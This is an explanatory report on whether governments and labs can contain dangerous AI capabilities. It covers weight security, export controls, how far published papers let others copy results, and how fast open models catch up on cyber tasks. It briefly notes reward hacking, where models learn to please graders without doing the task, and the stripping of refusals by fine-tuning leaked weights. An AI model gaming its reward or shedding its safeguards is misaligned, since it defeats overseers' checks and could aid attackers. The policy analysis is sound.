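# Can Governments and AI Laboratories Contain Dangerous AI Capabilities Once the Research Is Published?

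## What does it mean to contain an AI capability?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude can write software, look for mistakes in other people's code and answer specialist questions in biology. These abilities are useful to almost everyone, including people who want to break into a hospital's network or, in the worst case, make a pathogen. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use such models in their operations. The report also describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

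A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that would let a user cause severe harm. Containing it means keeping it from specified people or states for a specified time. Governments have tried to contain weapons through secrecy, export controls, vetting and inspection. How well these tools work for AI depends on what a model physically is and which parts of it can be moved.

### How developers make and deliver a model

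A general-purpose AI model learns from examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. The model's developer chooses a method (the network's design and training procedure), gathers a very large body of text, code and images, and trains the model on specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, step by step until the model's outputs fit the examples. The weights hold what the model has learned. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions, work through hard problems at length and refuse harmful requests.

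Building an AI capability takes data, algorithms and computing power, or compute, which *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) refers to by a common shorthand, the "AI triad". It also takes skilled staff to combine them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training a model takes far more hardware than running one. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, yet the finished model runs on a single cluster of a few. Anyone who obtains the weights can therefore use the model without paying to train it.

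Most leading companies deliver their best models as a hosted service. Users send requests to the company's servers and get answers back, but the weights stay on those servers. The company can screen requests, keep logs, close accounts and withdraw the model. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns against calling these open-weight models "open source", since many releases leave out the training data or the full code. Some models stay in-house, neither hosted for the public nor downloadable, though someone could still steal their weights. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports on staff at two leading developers who think some of their companies' unreleased models should stay in-house.

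### What can spread

Several things can pass from a developer to someone else, and they differ in how easy they are to copy and whether anyone can take them back.

The easiest thing to pass on is the existence proof, the knowledge that something can be done. One sentence can convey it, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards. When a company announces that its model finds serious flaws in widely used software, every rival learns that money spent on the same aim is unlikely to be wasted.

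The method consists of the network design, the training recipe and the many small tricks that make a large training run succeed. Some of this has been published and can't be withdrawn. The rest is in internal documents and people's heads, and a company has some chance of keeping it secret. If leading groups neither publish nor leak their methods, outsiders can learn only what the open-source community has worked out. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) places that knowledge perhaps several months behind the frontier.

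Code and data are files, so a copy works as well as the original. Özcan and colleagues note that outsiders cannot rebuild a model from scratch without them. The data worth guarding includes text and the reinforcement-learning environments that developers build. These environments are practice tasks with automatic scoring, where a model improves by trial and error. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists good ones, along with algorithmic secrets, as something that non-proliferation rules could cover. A thief who copies code or data keeps it permanently, but still needs the chips for a training run to produce a model from it.

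Weights are different because a single file holds the result of the whole process. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, roughly what a portable drive holds. Whoever has the file needs no training data, training cluster or permission. They can remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it, which means briefly training it on new examples, and they can do this unobserved. Licence terms do little to prevent this. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that testing is also harder because anyone can alter an open-weight model after release, so evaluators have to measure what it can do once someone has retrained it for harm.

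Even unpublished weights are hard to take back. Ordinary training spreads copies over many chips and saves a series of checkpoints, and a thief may have taken a copy before anyone started looking. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Even if a developer fully complied with a government order to destroy a model, a rival state would have no way to confirm it. Barnett wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, and parts of his case rest on models far more dangerous than today's, but the problem of confirming deletion applies to any file that somebody had the chance to copy.

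Hosted access is the only item on the list that a developer can recall. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for every foreign national, and the company cut off all customers rather than determine which of them were foreign nationals. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, treats the episode as proof that users outside the United States can lose a frontier model overnight. But users keep whatever the model has already given them, such as working attack code or a collection of answers they can use to train another model (a practice called distillation).

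Containment also has to account for skilled researchers. Nobody can copy them, and Barnett thinks that still fairly few can meaningfully advance the frontier. But they know things that no file contains, and they take that knowledge with them when they change jobs or countries. Restrictions in one place may simply move them to another that refuses to cooperate.

Chips belong in a separate category because limiting access to them restricts who can train a model and how many copies someone can run, but does not contain the capability. They appeal to regulators because they are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain. Kembery adopts an earlier description of compute as detectable, excludable and quantifiable, but those words don't fit ideas or files very well.

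### Which asset, from whom, for how long

Nobody can answer "Can governments contain AI?" without specifying which asset is to be kept from whom, and for how long. For example, a policy can meet or miss the goal of keeping a particular model's weights from criminal groups for a year.

Containment measures depend on the asset being protected. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists protecting weights from theft, keeping algorithmic insights secret, giving a limited set of users controlled access instead of releasing a model generally, and limiting publication of the weights of high-risk models. It also lists two ideas that need more research: models that run only on particular hardware and models that nobody can fine-tune into something dangerous.

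How strong a containment measure has to be depends on whom it is meant to stop. A lone criminal mostly uses what is free or for sale. An organised group can hack, bribe an employee or rent chips under a false name. A rival state has intelligence services and can also train its own model, so even a perfectly guarded model file may only delay it. A laboratory's security might be good enough to stop the lone criminal but far too weak to stop the state, so calling it simply "secure" or "insecure" would be misleading.

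Duration matters because a given level of ability tends to get cheaper to reproduce, so a barrier that works now may fail in three years. A delay is still useful if software makers, hospitals and public-health agencies use it to prepare.

Export controls on chips are a realistic way to reduce the number of players who can build the clusters used to train frontier models, which may hold hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. But the policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that they are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight GPUs in a basement. They can therefore slow a rival state that wants to train the next frontier model, but do almost nothing to stop a small group from running weights it has already downloaded.

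### The national-security approach

Some policies treat AI capabilities as state security assets and guard them with secrecy, export controls, vetted access and government testing. Security studies scholars call the political side of this "securitisation", which RUSI explains as recasting an issue as an existential threat, urgent enough to justify exceptional measures and a smaller group of decision-makers.

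*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) sets out the approach most clearly. It combines deterrence between great powers, nonproliferation to keep AI capabilities from more dangerous actors, and national competitiveness. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

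They argue that threats can restrain great powers, which have a lot to lose and can each expect rivals to sabotage an AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. Terrorists and small pariah states are less predictable. If threats cannot be relied on to change what such groups intend, the remaining option is to limit what they are able to do. States already do this by controlling fissile material, chemical precursors and biological agents, and Hendrycks and colleagues credit those controls with helping to keep catastrophes rare. They add that Washington worked with both Moscow and Beijing on such weapons out of self-preservation, and they expect the same motive to apply to AI, since no government gains when terrorists get a skilled AI virologist.

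The nonproliferation strategy that Hendrycks and colleagues propose has three parts. The first is compute security, which means knowing where high-end AI chips are and keeping them away from rogue actors. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat these chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would apply for a licence that names the chips and the recipient, trusted buyers would report every resale or relocation, and inspectors would compare the declared stock with the chips on site. Firmware, the low-level code that controls the hardware, could let a chip check its own location and shut down in an unauthorized country. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect these measures to stop every violation, but they want to reduce the number of working chips that rogue actors have.

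The argument for focusing on chips is based on a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its performance on standard benchmarks. This is good evidence that more compute produces better models, but weaker evidence that a group without much compute will stay incapable, which is the conclusion the argument needs. The correlation does not show how much compute a given ability will require in later years, and it is little help in predicting what a group can do with a model someone else trained.

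Information security is meant to deal with that second problem by protecting weights and research ideas. Hendrycks and colleagues aim to stop well-resourced terrorist organisations and insiders who would leak a model out of conviction, but they consider security against the strongest states "implausible". Closing every avenue of espionage could take years and would drive out foreign talent. They write that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most US AI companies. They accept that some secrets will get out, for instance when a researcher visits home and officials demand confidential ideas before letting them leave. A public release worries them more than theft by a rival power, because published weights reach everyone and are "irreversibly proliferated". They therefore propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with the skill of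 an expert virologist.

The remaining pillar, which they call AI security and others call AI safeguards, concerns models the public can use. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and verify customers' identities so that a virologist with a legitimate need could get more access than an anonymous user. Governments would test the safeguards, and developers would bear part of the liability for serious misuse. No single layer has to be perfect if the others catch what it misses. But most of these layers run on the company's servers and stop working if the weights leak, so this pillar depends heavily on the one before it.

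The plan is specific about what to contain and from whom. It aims to keep chips, weights, research ideas and hosted access from terrorists and rogue states, and it relies on deterrence for China. It is much less specific about how long containment should last. Toner reads it as a call to prevent access indefinitely, and she rejects that part. She accepts that bad actors exist and will try to do harm, and that one attack could be catastrophic, and she supports measures that delay the spread of a capability.

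Her alternative is for society to prepare for dangerous capabilities to spread and reduce the harm they do when they arrive. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already urged this as a complement to controls in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan take a similar position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They address the uranium comparison directly, arguing that nuclear controls were enforceable, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs a material that is hard to get, whereas the core techniques for building AI systems are already well known.

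## What does a published paper give to someone who wants to copy the result?

Even if the core techniques for building AI systems are already well known, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue, how easily someone can copy a result depends on how much of the work the paper describes. A research team usually gets a result by trying many approaches, dropping most of them and adjusting the rest until something works. A paper lets the reader skip part of that search, but the reader still has to do the training, and the paper may leave out the step that mattered most.

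### What each part of a paper saves

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) has nearly every part a machine-learning paper can have. In the paper, the Chinese company DeepSeek describes its model R1, which works through mathematics and programming problems at length before answering.

Readers learn from a paper's claimed result that the aim is reachable and what score to expect if they have copied the work properly. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, against 79.2% for o1, a model from OpenAI. DeepSeek itself used o1 in this way, comparing R1 with the scores OpenAI had published because its researchers had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China.

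Someone copying a result can learn from the published method which approach to take and which to skip. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a first version of its R1 model, purely by trial and error, without first showing it solutions written by people. Anyone who trusts the result can put off hiring experts to write thousands of solutions.

A published paper cites other papers for the components it does not explain in full. Those papers give their own methods and settings, so someone copying the result can reuse working components instead of inventing them.

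Settings are the numbers someone has to choose before training starts, such as how far each update moves the weights. The revised R1 paper gives them in detail. At each step, R1-Zero produced 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Answers were limited to 32,768 tokens (words or parts of words), and DeepSeek doubled that limit after 8,200 of the 10,400 steps. The run used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, at a cost DeepSeek estimates at $202,000. A copier who had to find good values by repeating runs of that size would soon run out of money. DeepSeek also warns that a rival algorithm did considerably worse in its test with one setting at 0.95, where most public code leaves it, than at 1.0.

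A paper that describes failed attempts saves a copier from repeating them, though many papers omit them. DeepSeek chose not to use a second neural network to grade reasoning problems because it had observed that, during long training, models learn to get high scores from such graders without doing the task well, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek did need a grader of this kind for general helpfulness, but used it only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps.

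Code removes the ambiguity in a written description, and it includes small choices that seemed too minor to mention. DeepSeek released R1's weights but not the code it used to train the model.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI showed o1 in September 2024. The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to write out a long "chain of thought" before answering. It also reported that accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent on each answer. It did not publish the algorithm, the data or the settings, and it hid the raw chain of thought from users. DeepSeek published R1 and a method for training it four months later, in January 2025.

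The algorithm at the centre of that method was older than o1. DeepSeek had described it in *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024) as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO simplifies PPO, a standard algorithm from 2017 that trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how good an answer is likely to turn out. GRPO drops the second model and instead compares several answers to the same question, which saves a lot of memory and computing.

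One round of GRPO begins with a question and a group of answers sampled from the model. A program then scores each answer. For a mathematics problem in R1's training, it compares the final result with the known solution and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. (R1-Zero also earned a reward for laying out its answer in the right format.) The next step converts each reward into an "advantage", which measures how much better or worse the answer did than the rest of its group:

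advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model gives four answers and the first and last are correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5 and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are then +1, −1, −1, +1. Training changes the weights to make the first and last answers more likely and the other two less likely. A method called clipping limits how much a single update can change these probabilities, and a penalty discourages large departures from a reference copy of the model.

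The formula gives a correct answer more influence on a hard question than on an easy one. If only the first of four answers is correct, its advantage is about +1.73 and each wrong answer's is about −0.58. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

This procedure includes no instructions for solving problems. Even so, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own working.

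GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1, had achieved much less in February 2024. In *DeepSeekMath*, it raised the score of a model with 7 billion weights on a set of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. That model's answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, and a neural network graded them. For R1, DeepSeek started from a model with 671 billion weights, graded reasoning problems with fixed rules and eventually allowed answers 64 times as long. Anyone could have read about GRPO before o1 appeared, but a gain of five points gave little reason to spend heavily on it. o1 showed that reinforcement learning on long answers could work well. DeepSeek may have been moving in that direction anyway, so it is hard to know how much o1's announcement helped.

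### What citations carry and what papers leave out

*DAPO* (2025) is a rare measurement of how far published techniques take a skilled team. Researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong tried to reproduce DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model from the Chinese company Alibaba. (A base model has had its main training but not the further training that teaches it to follow instructions.) DeepSeek had scored 47 points on AIME with the same base model, but the team's first run, using GRPO as published, scored 30. They complained that OpenAI and DeepSeek had concealed key details, and noted that other groups had also had trouble reproducing DeepSeek's results.

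They then found that the model's answers to a question were becoming nearly identical, so it had stopped exploring. It was also losing points for sound reasoning that hit the length limit, which made the reward misleading. When the team left these cut-off answers out of the calculation, the score rose to 36. Looser clipping, a gradual penalty for excessive length and a different way of weighting long answers raised it to 42. Questions whose answers were all right or all wrong contribute nothing under the formula, so the team's last change was to replace them with questions that produced mixed results, and the score reached 50. This took half as many training steps as DeepSeek had needed. The team published its results, code and data in March 2025, about two months after R1.

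Suppose the team had withheld the section on its improvements. The reference list would still name PPO, GRPO, the base model and the software framework. A reader who followed those references would score roughly 30 points, where the team began. On this benchmark, the cited techniques therefore accounted for 30 of the final 50 points and the new steps for the other 20. The split would be different for other tasks and teams, but the example shows that a team can withhold its main contribution and still reveal much of how to reach the result.

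A reference list can also suggest what kind of work a developer was doing. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model, cites DAPO, papers on data recipes for reasoning models and work on simulated environments for training AI agents. Such a list narrows the thousands of papers a copier might read to one or two hundred, though a citation doesn't prove that the developers used a technique, since they may only have compared their work with it.

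Training data and other things that the citations cannot supply are often more expensive. The revised R1 paper describes training questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and gives the number of each, but a copier would still need the questions themselves. Some of the data took ingenuity to build. The programming contests that DeepSeek drew on do not publish their test cases, so the company had another model write candidate tests and kept those that separated known correct programs from faulty ones.

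A paper also leaves much of the engineering to the reader. During training, DeepSeek's system had to generate answers on many machines, score them, update a very large model and move models in and out of GPU memory between stages. DeepSeek's paper describes this in about a page, but building it is a separate project. Skill is even harder to write down. Someone has to recognise from a falling curve that the model has stopped exploring, and the DAPO team had no published description of that failure in R1's training to work from.

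Copying a result also takes computing power. DeepSeek puts the cost of training R1 at $294,000, which made copying look cheap. That figure covers the reinforcement learning and some data preparation, but not the base model, which DeepSeek had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or the earlier trial runs on a smaller model.

### What the cheap reproductions reproduced

Small teams began copying parts of R1 within days. By May 2025 there were enough such projects for a survey, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Three of the best known each reproduced something different, on budgets that were either very low or never totalled.

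TinyZero, by Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, came closest to R1-Zero's original method. They used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen base model with 3 billion weights on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For less than $30 of computing, the model learned to try combinations and check them, though the smallest model they tried did not. This reproduced the way R1-Zero learned, but only in one narrow game.

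The s1 project, by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, reproduced the performance in a different way, through distillation. The team took a Qwen model with 32 billion weights that could already follow instructions and trained it on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, about seven GPU-hours, which costs tens of dollars at most. The trained model beat o1-preview, the early version of o1, on competition mathematics. But s1 used no reinforcement learning, so it did not show how to create such reasoning without a stronger model to copy from.

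The AI company Hugging Face led Open-R1, a project to rebuild the data and code that DeepSeek had not released. It published about 220,000 mathematics problems with reasoning generated by R1, and trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model that performed nearly as well as one of DeepSeek's small models. Hugging Face gave no overall cost, and the project did not repeat the reinforcement learning at R1's full size.

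All of these teams started from a model that somebody else had paid to train. The $30 is therefore the cost of the last step when a good base model is free to download, and we can infer very little from it about the cost of getting the same result without one.

### GPT-2, where the method was public

OpenAI had tried nearly the reverse in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. It published a paper on the model's design and on how it had gathered the training text, and released the smallest version. It held back the largest version, with 1.5 billion weights, because it feared that people would use it for fake news and spam. It also withheld the dataset and the training code. OpenAI released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November.

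In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young computer scientists from Brown University, became the first to publish a model of the same size and design as OpenAI's. They had rebuilt the dataset from the paper's description of how OpenAI collected web pages linked from the discussion site Reddit. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000 and paid for it with free cloud credits. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced his own copy in June. It had the right number of weights but turned out to be clearly weaker than the original, and he decided not to release it.

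The published method let people without a laboratory reproduce the full model if they could get the $50,000. Leahy's weaker copy shows that following the description was not enough on its own. OpenAI withheld its largest model from the public for about nine months, but Gokaslan and Cohen's equivalent was available after six.

### Does withholding a method buy time?

Gokaslan and Cohen, working with donated computing, needed six months to match GPT-2 using its published method. DeepSeek needed four months to match o1 without a published method, but it had hundreds of GPUs, a strong base model and the researchers who had invented GRPO. Because the copiers' resources differed so much, DeepSeek's faster time doesn't show that secrecy is useless.

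OpenAI's secrecy about the method behind o1 delayed DeepSeek by at most four months, since that was the whole lag. DeepSeek would have needed some of that time anyway to write software and assemble problems. Computing time explains little of the delay, because the two main training stages took less than twelve days in total. DeepSeek probably spent a good part of the four months finding out what worked, and a published method would have shortened that work.

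OpenAI had already revealed the general approach behind o1 when it mentioned reinforcement learning and longer answers, so DeepSeek knew more than that such a model was possible. DeepSeek also acknowledges that some web pages in its base model's training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, although it says it did not add such material deliberately. Neither fact makes R1 a simple copy, but both make it harder to say how quickly a rival could have matched o1 knowing only that it existed.

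Secrecy seems to have held back smaller teams for longer than large ones. Alibaba released a preview of its own reasoning model, QwQ-32B, before the end of 2024. TinyZero, Open-R1 and DAPO appeared after DeepSeek had published its method, and built directly on it. Knowing that a result is possible helps most when a team already has the staff and computing power to search for a method, while a published method also helps teams without those resources.

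This supports the claim that withholding methods buys time, but the time was short. OpenAI gained at most a few months over well-equipped rivals, and its protection against everyone else lasted only until one of those rivals chose to publish.

### How far laboratories have stopped publishing

Leading American laboratories had begun to share less of their research well before o1. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* that top companies were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers. When he asked the head of one major AI company whether it planned to publish its discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy. Google had published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and OpenAI built GPT on it. By early 2024, Google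 was sharing little about the inner workings of its Gemini models, and OpenAI was releasing very little about its most advanced work. Anthropic said it would keep publishing its safety research but was withholding findings on capabilities for competitive reasons. Meta was still the exception to this trend.

Companies still publish many papers, but they have largely stopped describing how their best models work. This trend continued in 2025. In April, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

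Chinese developers and academic groups have filled part of the gap. The DAPO team released its code, data and settings. Open-model reports such as *Step 3.5 Flash* build on published research into reasoning methods that hardly existed when OpenAI announced o1. Someone trying to copy a result in 2026 can learn much less from the strongest American laboratories than in 2019, but still has detailed instructions for building models some way behind theirs.

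Most of this secrecy is commercial, though laboratories have also withheld findings on security grounds. In December 2026 OpenAI published a joint statement with Anthropic announcing that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had consulted the US government on what to disclose and when, and they withheld the methods. Even so, the statement gives a capable mathematician a useful start, because it reveals that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics rather than in badly written software, that they are not in the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers, and that two teams found them independently.

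## How quickly does a new capability become cheap and widely available?

DeepSeek took four months to match o1. This delay between a capability's first appearance and its reproduction by others is called replication lag. A rich company can often reproduce a capability within months, but a group with $100,000 has to wait until the cost of training falls far enough or someone releases a model for free.

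### Why the frontier gets dearer while old abilities get cheaper

Lennart Heim, Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown explain the basic mechanism in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The cost of training a model to a given standard falls because chips deliver more computing per dollar and researchers find methods that need less computing for the same result. A university can eventually train a model that only a large company could afford a few years earlier, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. But the large company can put the same savings into a better model, which they call the performance effect, so it can stay ahead even as the capability it developed spreads widely.

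Training frontier models gets more expensive because leading companies spend the savings on larger training runs and raise their budgets as well.

In 2025, Toner distinguished two kinds of policy target, frontier and fixed-capability. A government that wants to know how fast the best models are improving has a frontier target, and it can watch the handful of companies with the largest computing clusters. Stopping novices from hacking the power grid is a fixed-capability target. The skill needed to attack a given grid stays roughly the same, but more people can afford a model with that skill every year.

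Toner estimates that a task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. She compares this to an imaginary world in which the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. *Open-weight models*, a digest of work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a shorter time than Toner's estimate. In August 2025 the group found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the benchmark scores of frontier models within a year or less.

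### How far open-weight models trail

Most attempts to measure replication lag compare open-weight models with the best closed ones, because a capability becomes widely available once a developer publishes the weights of a model that has it.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared them using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and measured the lag from the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

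That test is generous, since a model can pass it while probably still being somewhat worse. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took more than eight months to get from one to the other. Six months therefore seems a better estimate than four of how long an open model takes to become fully as good. An earlier Epoch study found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so on this index the lag has not been shrinking.

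The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind the first closed model to reach its level on a different composite score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. This method measures the gap on the day an open model comes out, so it leaves out the following weeks or months, when closed models improve and users of open ones are waiting for the next release.

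Composite scores cover mathematics, science and general knowledge as well as any dangerous capabilities. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides more direct evidence on cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. V4-Pro was level with a model released five months before it.

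AISI also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this network as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and a model may stall on them because it is bad at long plans rather than at hacking.

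AISI warns against applying these figures to other abilities, so a health ministry cannot use them to estimate how soon open models will match closed ones at biological design. It also says the result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in cyber ability it saw in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in April 2026.

Other 2026 measurements of the lag mostly fall between four and eight months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed with AISI on GLM-5.2's cyber lag, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model equal overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Separately, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind leading American models. Lyptus Research measured the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, in human working time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber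 capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that Lyptus estimated a lag of 5.7 months and found that task length had also been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. These figures imply that open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

### One model can have several lags

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how much the speed of spread depends on the task. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026, and Kimi K3 completed it about three months later, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But Kimi K3 succeeded in only one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5.

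The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. Open models therefore lagged by three months in taking over a small, badly defended network at least once, but had not caught up in producing working browser exploits.

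That second gap then narrowed quickly. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* gives the company's own scores. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on finding software flaws, slightly above the 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, it reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. Only weeks earlier, CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on that test. Nobody had independently verified Z.ai's figures, and Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently. Z.ai says it made GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2's base model more reinforcement learning, so the improvement, if real, did not require a new base model.

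Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, five months after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to do so. Anthropic has an interest in how people see this release, because it competes with Z.ai and had kept its own model restricted. But an outside estimate of the lag is similar. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch's index built for cyber tasks and placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

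The most capable models have improved again since then. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much better defended simulated network, with no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If open models lag by about six months, they would have the same ability some time in 2027, but that is an extrapolation from easier tests.

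### How long until a small group could train its own?

The companies behind these open models are large and well funded. How soon a small group could afford to train a model with a given ability depends on how fast the cost of training one falls, and estimates of that rate vary widely.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) examined more than 200 results from models built between 2012 and 2023. It estimated that the computing needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the yearly gain at about sixfold, with a range from no gain to fiftyfold. That same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, estimated that the computing needed to reach a level somebody has already reached falls by a factor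 of 16 to 60 a year, which is known as "catch-up" progress. Catching up should be easier than leading because developers can use published methods and distillation.

A simple formula turns these rates into waiting times. If a capability costs C to train today and the cost falls by a factor of r every year, it will cost C/rᵗ after t years. Setting this equal to a group's budget B gives:

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

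Suppose the capability costs $100 million and the group has $100,000. The cost has to fall a thousandfold before the group can afford it. If the cost falls threefold each year, that takes ln(1,000)/ln(3), or about 6.3 years. The table also shows the wait at the other rates and for a group with ten times as much money.

| Yearly fall in cost | Source of the rate | Wait with $100,000 | Wait with $1 million |
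|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 6.3 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | Epoch AI, central estimate | 3.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI, low end | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high end | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes a constant rate and ignores the staff and data that a training run needs. The three estimates count only reductions in the amount of computing needed, so cheaper chips would shorten the wait. The uncertainty in r matters more than these limitations, because the group with $100,000 would wait 1.8 years at the top of Epoch's range and forever at the bottom.

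The formula also assumes that the group has to train the model itself, which is often false. If a company with a large budget reaches the same level after six months and publishes the weights, the small group only has to pay to run them. The waits in the table therefore apply only if nobody releases, leaks or sells a model with the same ability in the meantime. For cyber skills up to about the level of Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 seems to have ended the wait already.

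### Do the savings reach small developers?

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025) gives a good reason to doubt the faster rates. Earlier work implied that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues retrained small models with and without the main inventions of those years and could account for less than a tenfold gain. With other inventions from the literature added, the total was still less than a hundredfold.

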